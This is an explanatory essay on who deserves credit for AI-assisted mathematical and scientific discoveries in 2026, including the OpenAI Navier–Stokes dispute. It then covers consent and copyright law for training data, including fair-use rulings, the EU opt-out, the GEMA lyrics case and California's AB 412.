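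Their force was too rough to satisfy the Clay Institute's conditions. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose layer *n* contributes a ripple of sin(4ⁿ*x*)/2ⁿ. The ripples' heights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so their total never exceeds 1. But their steepest slopes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum is a jagged curve with no definite slope anywhere. If the heights shrink much faster, for instance as 1/2 to the power *n*², the sum is smooth. The hard part is getting a smooth force from layers that are still strong enough to produce a blowup.

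Córdoba and his colleagues had made partial progress. Córdoba (2025) and two co-authors proved blowup for the Boussinesq equations, which model fluids driven by differences in density. The force in their proof has a smoothness of about 1.15, on a scale where 1 means that the slope exists and varies continuously, but the prize problem requires derivatives of every order. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already kept every spatial derivative under control for a simpler equation, which describes flow through porous material, as OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* acknowledges. So the published papers contained the strategy and, for the simpler equation, a way around its main defect.

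Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. Their claim to credit is the easiest to check, because their papers are dated and anyone can read them.

### Two projects and a rumour

About a year before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic. They used models from several companies, including OpenAI. By August 2026 they had found smooth forces that cause blowup in the Euler equations. They also proved blowup with smooth forces for porous media and for the Boussinesq equations. *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, one of the papers they released, describes cold, heavy fluid lying above warm, light fluid. Warm fluid that moves up enters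 colder surroundings, and buoyancy pushes it further. This instability amplifies the layers.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side of the timeline. Most of the other dates come from Quanta Magazine and Scientific American.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
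| 22 August | They have a version verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI staff hear a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and set the model to work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started |
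| 6 September | OpenAI has a verified Lean version and offers the pair a joint announcement |
| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes the pair's results just before midnight, with a statement about OpenAI's conduct |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |
| 11 September | 25 Fields medallists publish a declaration about AI companies and mathematics |

OpenAI proved versions C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches long and thin, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof. Separately, nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no force.

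The rumour was wrong about the details, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI recognises their priority on that result. They had not finished a proof of the full Navier–Stokes problem, so priority on the prize problem is not in serious doubt. The dispute is over whether OpenAI reached its result independently.

### Whether private drafts reached the model

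Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge entered all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout their work on the problem. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of their progress and then adopted the same method for the full problem. Buckmaster also asked whether their private material had played a part, though he has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used it.

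OpenAI denies using the pair's work. Sébastien Bubeck, one of its researchers, told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model had no live web access, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. The company's announcement was more guarded about training. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

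Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer denial that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could possibly have influenced the system, even through training. The two statements may be compatible. The pair had been working for about a year, and the quoted denial covers the breakthrough of 15 August but not the earlier drafts.

Neither side can prove much from the resemblance between the proofs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different", as Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. That seems right for Euler, where OpenAI's proof uses no force. For Navier–Stokes, Howlett reports that OpenAI's method is similar to the one the pair used. But OpenAI had given all four versions of the problem to different groups of agents. Versions C and D permit a force, so agents working on them could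 have tried one without any hint from the pair. The agents could also have found the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the stored copy of the web they had access to. Two groups that start from the same papers may well arrive at similar proofs without copying each other.

Texts on rare subjects can have unusual influence on a model, and before September almost nobody had written about smooth forces that make the Euler equations blow up. So OpenAI can't dismiss the worry just by pointing out that a few drafts are a tiny part of its training data.

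A better test would be to look for something that appears in both the drafts and OpenAI's proof but in no published paper, such as an odd choice of constants or an unnecessary step. OpenAI could also let an independent examiner search its training data for passages from the drafts. According to TNW, it would also help to know which products and plans the pair used, whether their data was eligible for training, and what the agents' logs contain. The plan matters because OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

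On 13 September, *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that no evidence proved the pair's private work had trained the model. An editor deciding on that record should call the question unresolved and not accuse OpenAI of plagiarism.

The answer would also affect credit less than the argument implies. If the drafts only made the model slightly better at mathematics in general, Buckmaster and Alpöge would have a complaint about their data but little claim to the Navier–Stokes proof. If the proof used a particular step from the drafts, they would deserve credit for that step and perhaps a share of the result. Either way, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would still deserve credit for the strategy.

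The rumour, however, did reach OpenAI, and Altman confirmed that it prompted the attempt. A fair history of the proof would mention the rumour, because news that a rival has solved a famous problem is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on the same problem, even if the news contains no mathematics.

### An argument about authorship

The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI offered. According to TNW, Bubeck promised the pair all the academic accolades for the result in his first message to Alpöge. At the time, OpenAI believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, and learned otherwise when Bubeck spoke to Buckmaster.

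Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from his own work. He says one option was for Buckmaster to be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that version. Buckmaster also took a remark about ruining his career as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for the remark and says he retracted it immediately. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either account of these private conversations.

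Whichever account is right, a company can't grant authorship of a proof in a negotiation. Writing a readable version could have earned Buckmaster credit for explaining the proof, but not for finding it.

### Guidance, computing and a company as author

Bubeck also told Alpöge that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. By OpenAI's own account, people did quite a lot. They chose the problems and sent different versions to different groups. After the Euler proof, they moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that proof to work from. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others, including the group that succeeded.

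None of this required much knowledge of fluids. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. The staff seem to have done the job of a large laboratory's director, and they deserve credit for organising the work. It is misleading to say the project had "very little human input", though the phrase may be fair for the mathematics alone.

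That still leaves the model a good deal of credit. In less than four days, it turned a strategy that had produced rough forces into a proof with a smooth force, for a fluid with viscosity. Córdoba told Howlett that he and Martínez-Zoroa, who invented the strategy, were "a little bit in shock", so the last step probably wasn't routine.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, roughly what a person could read in 120 lifetimes at two hours a day. Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Few mathematics departments could spend that on one problem. Mills asks what happens when a company that sells tools to scientists can also compete with them using far greater resources. OpenAI's money helps explain why it finished first, but doesn't make it the discoverer.

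OpenAI is the only author named on the Euler paper and on *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) remarks that the company is the author even though the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together. A company's name is useful for knowing whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't identify who can explain and defend the argument, as journals expect an author to do. By Bubeck's account, the people who ran the project were not experts in its subject.

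Lean makes this less serious than it would have been ten years ago, because nobody has to take OpenAI's word that the steps are correct. People still have to confirm that the theorem the computer checked is the one mathematicians meant, and Lean can't check whether a paper credits earlier work fairly. The Euler paper does this reasonably well. Its introduction cites six works that Martínez-Zoroa wrote with others, five of them with Córdoba. Later it mentions that the two "also use" one layer to amplify a smaller one. A careful editor would ask whether the system took the idea from their work or the researchers noticed the similarity afterwards, because the wording leaves this open.

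### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. One of them, Tao (2026), posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value such problems mainly for the understanding gained by solving them. They write that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, which raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". A week later, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration.

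The medallists write that language models can now solve major outstanding problems, and they refer to "AI-conceived ideas", so they aren't claiming that models only replay human writing. They complain that these ideas depend both on the earlier work of mathematicians, which the models build on, and on the mathematicians who afterwards have to simplify the proofs, connect them to other results and teach them. In their view, a proof is unfinished until it has been explained, and a company that announces an unexplained proof has taken credit for a job that others must complete.

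Missing citations are a fairer criticism of some releases than of others. OpenAI's Euler paper, for example, has a detailed historical introduction. Haste is a stronger criticism, and it applies to people as well. Buckmaster called the pair's own Euler paper "AI slop" and apologised for it. He said they had meant to spend longer on the writing but felt forced to publish once word of their progress had leaked.

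Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics*, agreed that the companies' goals differ from those the medallists describe, but disputed the medallists' picture of their own profession, arguing that mathematicians haven't taken good care of students and ideas either. This suggests that a committee shouldn't assume the credit was fair before AI arrived, though it doesn't excuse a company that leaves out a source.

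### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can read

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge should therefore get credit for the early direction, and Claude for many of the last steps. His account deserves some weight because he gives away credit he could have kept. But he works for Anthropic, so the full record of prompts would be better evidence.

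The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and would probably understand very little. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians had already begun to argue about what such proofs are worth. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, holds that academic mathematics aims at understanding and that answers, though useful, are not its main value. He thinks usefulness can't be separated from understanding, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out what to ask. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He points out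 that standards of proof have changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, though it runs to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He expects that it may take a whole community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces.

Both can be right, because proving a theorem and explaining why it is true are separate achievements. The first proof settles whether the theorem is true, even if nobody can follow it, provided a computer has checked it. Whoever explains why the theorem is true may deserve as much praise as whoever first proved it. Cohn's argument is a good reason to give a separate prize for the explanation, but a weak reason to deny that Alpöge and Claude proved the theorem.

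The explanation may also come sooner than one would expect from 17 million lines. Five days after the release, a version of 76,000 lines appeared. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his computer checks confirmed this version too. Reading it at one line per second would take less than three days. It is still written for computers, but specialists could plausibly study it section by section.

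### An enzyme system that two groups found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

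Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Published data could explain the match. Databases contain genes that nobody has noticed yet, so two groups who search the same sequences for the same kind of pattern can find the same system. Coincidence is easier to believe here than it would be for a long proof, which involves many choices. If Anthropic's account is true, both groups made the discovery, and the Copenhagen team made it first, although Anthropic announced it first. By early October nobody had established what the enzymes do, so either group could still earn credit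 for that.

Mestre also suspects that the agents had guidance. If Anthropic's biologists told them roughly where to look, the biologists deserve some of the credit that would otherwise go to Claude. The Copenhagen team would deserve some of it only if those instructions came, directly or indirectly, from the team's work. The conversations with Claude might help settle this by showing what the team already knew and when, but they are also the reason for suspecting a leak.

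### Authors who credit the model

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song avoided most of these difficulties by saying plainly what they had and hadn't done. On 23 November 2026 they posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The method uses no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", naming the model as 6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Scott Aaronson describes the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

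It is reasonable for the three to sign a paper whose main ideas they say they didn't have, because they checked the argument, made it readable, and can answer questions about it and correct it if necessary. That is most of what journals ask of an author, and OpenAI's corporate byline lacks it. A prize for having the best idea would be harder to justify. A committee could instead honour the three for checking and explaining the argument, and name the model in the citation.

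The statement leaves out where the model got its ideas. The authors could report their prompts and the model's replies, but they couldn't inspect its training data. Specialists can compare the method with earlier algorithms and credit any it builds on, as they did with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### Proving where an idea came from

Literal replay can't account for these three mathematical results, because nobody had published the proofs or the algorithm before. It could still explain other results, and the enzyme dispute shows how hard it can be to rule out. If Claude had learned from the Copenhagen conversations, it would have been repeating a finding that looked new to everyone else. A web search wouldn't reveal this, because the conversations were never online.

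The Navier–Stokes proof clearly depended on earlier work, but the credit for that work belongs to a few people rather than to the internet as a whole. Millions of pages helped the model learn English and algebra, while two mathematicians supplied the strategy. Thanking "humanity" for the proof would give Martínez-Zoroa the same credit as someone who had posted unrelated text online. Buckmaster, by contrast, said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

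When developers keep their training data closed, their denials that they used unpublished work are less convincing, even if true. OpenAI may be right that the drafts had no effect, and Anthropic may be right that the transcripts never reached its model, but outsiders have to take their word for it, and a developer that had used the material could issue the same denials. The mathematician Portegies, who took part in a workshop in Leiden on AI and mathematics, told Scientific American that work on AI proofs often retreats "behind closed doors" because of commercial interest. The workshop produced the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed.

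After OpenAI released a large collection of further results on 6 October, the Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It added that an advisory group whose support OpenAI had claimed opposes any testing of advanced problems on companies' internal models. If companies used only public models for these tests, outsiders could try the same model on the same problem. They still wouldn't know what the model had learned from, because developers keep the training data of their public models secret too.

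Developers could keep a dated record of what went into each model and, instead of publishing it all, let an examiner whom both sides trust search it when a dispute arises. Researchers can protect themselves by depositing a dated copy of a draft with a third party before they show it to a chatbot. The copy would prove who had the idea first, though not that a model had used the draft.

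## Checking whether writers consented and whether the law required it

A developer's right to train a model on a writer's work depends on whether she agreed and, if she didn't, whether the law required her agreement. A dated draft can show who had an idea first, but it doesn't settle either question. People often answer one and assume they have answered the other. Critics call the training theft because nobody asked the writers. Developers cite a court ruling in their favour as if it proved that the writers had nothing to complain about.

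The woman who explained gluten on a baking forum almost certainly never agreed to help train a chatbot. She probably owns the copyright in her post, because US copyright begins as soon as someone writes down something original. But copyright has always allowed some uses without permission. A reviewer, for example, can quote a novel even if the novelist objects.

### Five things that pass for consent

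Gao, Biderman and colleagues discussed consent at length earlier than most dataset makers. In *The Pile* (2021), which describes a free collection of training text, they asked whether each source was public, whether collecting it complied with the host's terms of service, and whether the writers had consented. They counted unclear consent as no consent. They observed that people rarely read terms of service, so complying with the terms doesn't mean the writers agreed. Even so, they included Books3, a collection of pirated books that Cooper and colleagues later used to test for memorisation, and defended their use of copyrighted text as fair use.

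The clearest form of consent is a signed licence, which can state what a developer may use, for what purpose and at what price. Werdmuller (2026), in *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, lists OpenAI's deals with News Corp, Axel Springer and the *Financial Times*, and one between Amazon and the *New York Times*. These deals are all between companies, and most journalists don't own the copyright in their articles, so their employers can agree without asking them. A publisher's signature is therefore good evidence that the training was lawful but only weak evidence that the writers wanted it. American screenwriters have gained slightly more through their union. Their 2026 contract entitles them to written notice when a studio intends to train models on their work, and to a discussion of compensation, but doesn't give them a right to refuse.

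An open licence gives everyone permission in advance, on certain conditions. Wikipedia's lets anyone copy and adapt its text, even for profit, if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. Its editors have therefore agreed to a great deal of copying, but a chatbot that explains yeast without mentioning Wikipedia doesn't give the credit they asked for. It's hard to say what proper credit would look like when an answer depends on thousands of pages. The conditions also apply only where someone needs permission, so if training is fair use, a developer can ignore them, and the editors have no more protection than a novelist who reserved every right.

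A platform's terms of service usually let it copy what its users post, and often let it pass the material on. Users tend to accept these terms years before anyone thinks of a new use for their posts, and may find it hard to withdraw permission. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users tried to delete their answers in protest, and the site restored them. A platform can also decide to forbid crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, even if some of its users would be glad to help train a model.

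A website can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a robots.txt file, a short list of which programs may visit which pages. This is free, but it works only if the crawler's operator complies. Ziff Davis, a digital media publisher, sued OpenAI under a US law against bypassing technical barriers. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that the court dismissed that claim because robots.txt directives are "merely requests". The ruling didn't depend on whether the copying was lawful. A robots.txt file also doesn't help the forum baker, because only the forum's owner can edit it.

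In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues measured how quickly such refusals had spread by checking the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains. These domains supplied text to three widely used datasets, including C4, a filtered collection of web pages. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, but 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Much of this increase came within a single year. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, and often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt file.

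Those figures describe what site owners wanted in 2024. Common Crawl had collected C4's pages in 2019, so the new restrictions came too late to keep that text out of the dataset, and they don't show that anybody ignored a refusal. But so many owners objected once they knew about AI training that the earlier lack of restrictions was poor evidence of approval. Some tools for refusing crawlers have since become harder to ignore. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

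Most writers in a training corpus never said whether their work could be used. Courts sometimes infer permission from silence, which lawyers call an implied licence. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a US court held that a writer who knew how to stop Google from showing stored copies of his pages, and didn't, had implicitly allowed it. The newspapers suing OpenAI deny that they gave any such licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They seem to have the better argument for older text. Someone who posted about bread in 2008 probably expected search engines to find her post, but she couldn't have objected to chatbots that didn't exist. A site owner who knows about AI crawlers today and does nothing to stop them comes closer to agreeing.

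### Four factors in fair use

If consent is missing or doubtful, a US developer has to rely on fair use. The Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the copier. "Transformative" use, which adds something new or serves a different purpose, counts in the copier's favour.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Facts get less protection than fiction.
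3. How much of the work the copier used.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the factors together, with most attention to purpose and market effect. Both sides cite *Authors Guild v. Google*, which an appeals court in New York decided in 2015. Google had scanned whole books and let people search them, but it showed only short snippets. The court found this to be fair use, partly because the snippets were no substitute for buying the book.

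In the first three major rulings on AI training, all from 2025, the trial judges weighed the factors as follows.

| Factor | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (training) | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | For | For |
| Nature of the work | For | Against | Against |
| Amount used | For | For | For |
| Market effect | Against | For | For, because the authors lacked evidence |
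| Result | Not fair use | Fair use | Fair use |

### A search engine that never showed the copied text

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are free for anyone to use. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

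On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld that decision. It was the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose much like Westlaw's. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function on headnotes.

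Ross's product only found existing passages and wrote nothing. The judges stressed this, so the ruling doesn't settle how the law applies to chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test how far the ruling's reasoning extends. The ruling is relevant to chatbots in one respect. Ross lost even though its customers never saw a headnote, so a developer can lose even if its outputs contain none of the text it copied, at least when it built the product to replace the source.

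Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, objected that a headnote shouldn't have this much protection. In its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court got "merger" wrong, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Ross says it intends to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

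### Bought books and pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". Scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each scan replaced the paper copy. But keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained a model on some of them.

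The authors hadn't claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books, so Alsup didn't have to decide how the law would treat such copies. That limits the ruling, because researchers have since extracted nearly all of one *Harry Potter* book from an older Claude model.

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library, and it had good reason to settle. US courts can award between $750 and $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful. For some 480,000 titles, damages could have totalled between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, puts the payout at $3,100 per title. Some authors thought this was small compared with the continuing threat they see from AI companies.

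Anthropic paid the $3,100 per book because of where it got the books. Alsup had already ruled that training on them was lawful. Under his ruling, Anthropic would have owed the authors nothing if it had bought a second-hand copy of each book and scanned it. Not everyone whose book was in the library was paid. Many of the seven million files were duplicates, or books whose owners hadn't registered the copyright in time to qualify. Werdmuller cites reporting that many publishers kept settlement money even when the rights had gone back to the author.

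### Market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same federal district. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative and ruled for Meta. But he wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders" for using their work.

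His reason was a theory he called market dilution. Suppose a model trained on romance novels helps people publish thousands of new ones. None of these copies an earlier book, but readers have only so much time and money, so the novelists whose books were used to train the model sell fewer copies. Chhabria thought this harm should count under the fourth factor and would often decide the case. The thirteen authors had barely mentioned it and offered no useful evidence, so Meta won on the record before him.

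Alsup had rejected much the same complaint, comparing it to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books. Chhabria replied that no teacher can give one person the power to produce countless competing works. The comparison with schoolchildren fits the act of learning but leaves out scale, which courts should weigh under the fourth factor if that factor is about markets.

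Authors also argue that training without a licence costs them the licence fee. Both California judges thought this was circular, since writers lose a fee only if the law entitles them to one. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* describes how the judge in the Ross case did count the harm to a possible market for training data. The argument is less circular than it was in 2020, because some developers now pay to license text of this kind. But a company may buy a licence to get tidy files or avoid a lawsuit, so a payment doesn't prove that the law required it.

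### The cases against OpenAI

The next major ruling will probably come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R. R. Martin. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to rule without a trial on whether training was fair use. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* gives 6 November as the deadline for the final briefs, with no hearing date set.

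Outside groups have filed 56 briefs to advise the judge. By Kang's count, 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 support the defendants and eight support neither. At least 44 discuss market dilution.

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI copied their work without paying and built products that compete with it. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, adds that a market for training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. The Association of American Publishers warned that large numbers of machine-written books would reduce its members' revenue and visibility. Unions of creative workers quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that genre novelists would worry more about losing Amazon sales as the models improved. The prediction is evidence that people at OpenAI foresaw the harm, but it doesn't show how large the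 harm has been.

The US government supports OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) argues that courts must judge each use of a work separately. Copying an article to train a model is one use, and showing text to a customer is another. Training by itself shows nothing to the public, so it can't replace the article. Outputs may compete with the article, but the department says this competition doesn't count as harm under copyright law if they don't closely resemble the article's protected wording. Even if it did, the department argues, the public benefits of language models would outweigh it.

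The department argues against dilution with the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. It says that if dilution were good law, she would have owed Hemingway money for everything she published. Dilution doesn't quite imply that absurd result, because Chhabria's concern was that a single product could produce enough competing books to swamp a market, which Didion could not have done.

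Most of the government's argument depends on separating training from outputs. In practice the two are linked, because companies spend billions of dollars on training in order to sell what the model can do. Four weeks after the government filed its statement, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross even though none of the copied headnotes had reached Ross's customers. New York judges don't have to follow the Third Circuit, and a general-purpose chatbot differs more from a newspaper than Ross's search engine did from Westlaw. Still, the ruling makes it harder to argue that copying for training never harms a market.

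The government is also divided on the issue. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, in an early version of a report on AI training, endorsed a theory like Chhabria's, while conceding that it was "uncharted territory". The Justice Department says the Office's view deserves no deference. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, calls the theory unconstitutional.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, supports OpenAI because it fears how the dilution theory would affect everyone else. It argues that Julia Quinn has no right to keep romances written with AI off the market, even if readers buy them instead of her *Bridgerton* novels. Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it."

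Their worry about genres is reasonable, because nobody should own Regency romance. But EFF goes too far when it says, in a passage Werdmuller quotes, that publishers would gain "unchecked veto power" over any work that might compete with theirs. Under Chhabria's theory, only a developer that had copied protected books would have to defend itself, and someone who wrote a romance without copying a book would still owe nothing. The better objection is that dilution counts lost sales that copyright never guaranteed. A judge would need some way to separate the sales Quinn lost because the developer copied her books from those she would have lost to any machine that writes well.

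Stein could also rule differently on different practices. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably isn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). That distinction fits the Google Books ruling well, because it depends on whether readers can use the answer as a substitute for the page.

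### Europe's opt-out and the nine songs

In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a text copy it for data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For text on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine texts for scientific research even if the rights holder objects. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have also had to adopt a policy for respecting these reservations and publish a summary of their training data.

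This gives a refusal a legal effect that it may lack in the US. A robots.txt directive that an American judge called a mere request could bar commercial mining in Europe, if it meets the legal requirements. But writers who do nothing still count as allowing the mining. A large newspaper can pay someone to keep its settings up to date, while the forum baker may not know that she has the right to opt out. Opting out today also won't remove her old post from a finished model.

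GEMA, which represents more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in the chatbot's answers, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports. The mining exception does not cover memorised lyrics, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The law allows copying a text to analyse it, but a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics has kept more than the results of an analysis.

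According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court accepted that removing text from a trained model is difficult but still made providers responsible for preventing further infringement. A developer might have to filter outputs or retrain later models. The reasoning helps people whose work a model has memorised, who tend to be famous, but offers little to writers whose work the model learned from without storing their sentences.

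OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an entry in the law firm Hogan Lovells' database, lists the appeal as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice would clarify some of the same questions. Anyone relying on the Munich ruling should check the status of both cases.

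### California's disclosure bill

A right to refuse or sue is of limited use to writers who can't find out what a model was trained on. California's bill AB 412 would require developers of generative models to disclose the copyrighted works they used in training. Supporters say this would give creative workers some leverage against large technology companies. They have a point, because a writer usually can't detect her influence on a closed model. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* discovered the scale of Anthropic's downloading only by suing, which most writers can't afford to do.

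EFF opposed the bill in a June 2026 post that Techdirt republished. It argues that nobody could comply, because the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works. Software companies can register code without making it public, and a story on a message board may not identify its owner. The bill would also apply to hobbyists and open-source projects, although amendments exempted universities and government bodies. Large companies could hire people to do the work, but small ones might give up. EFF adds that federal courts are already deciding these questions and that copyright owners "have no problem" suing.

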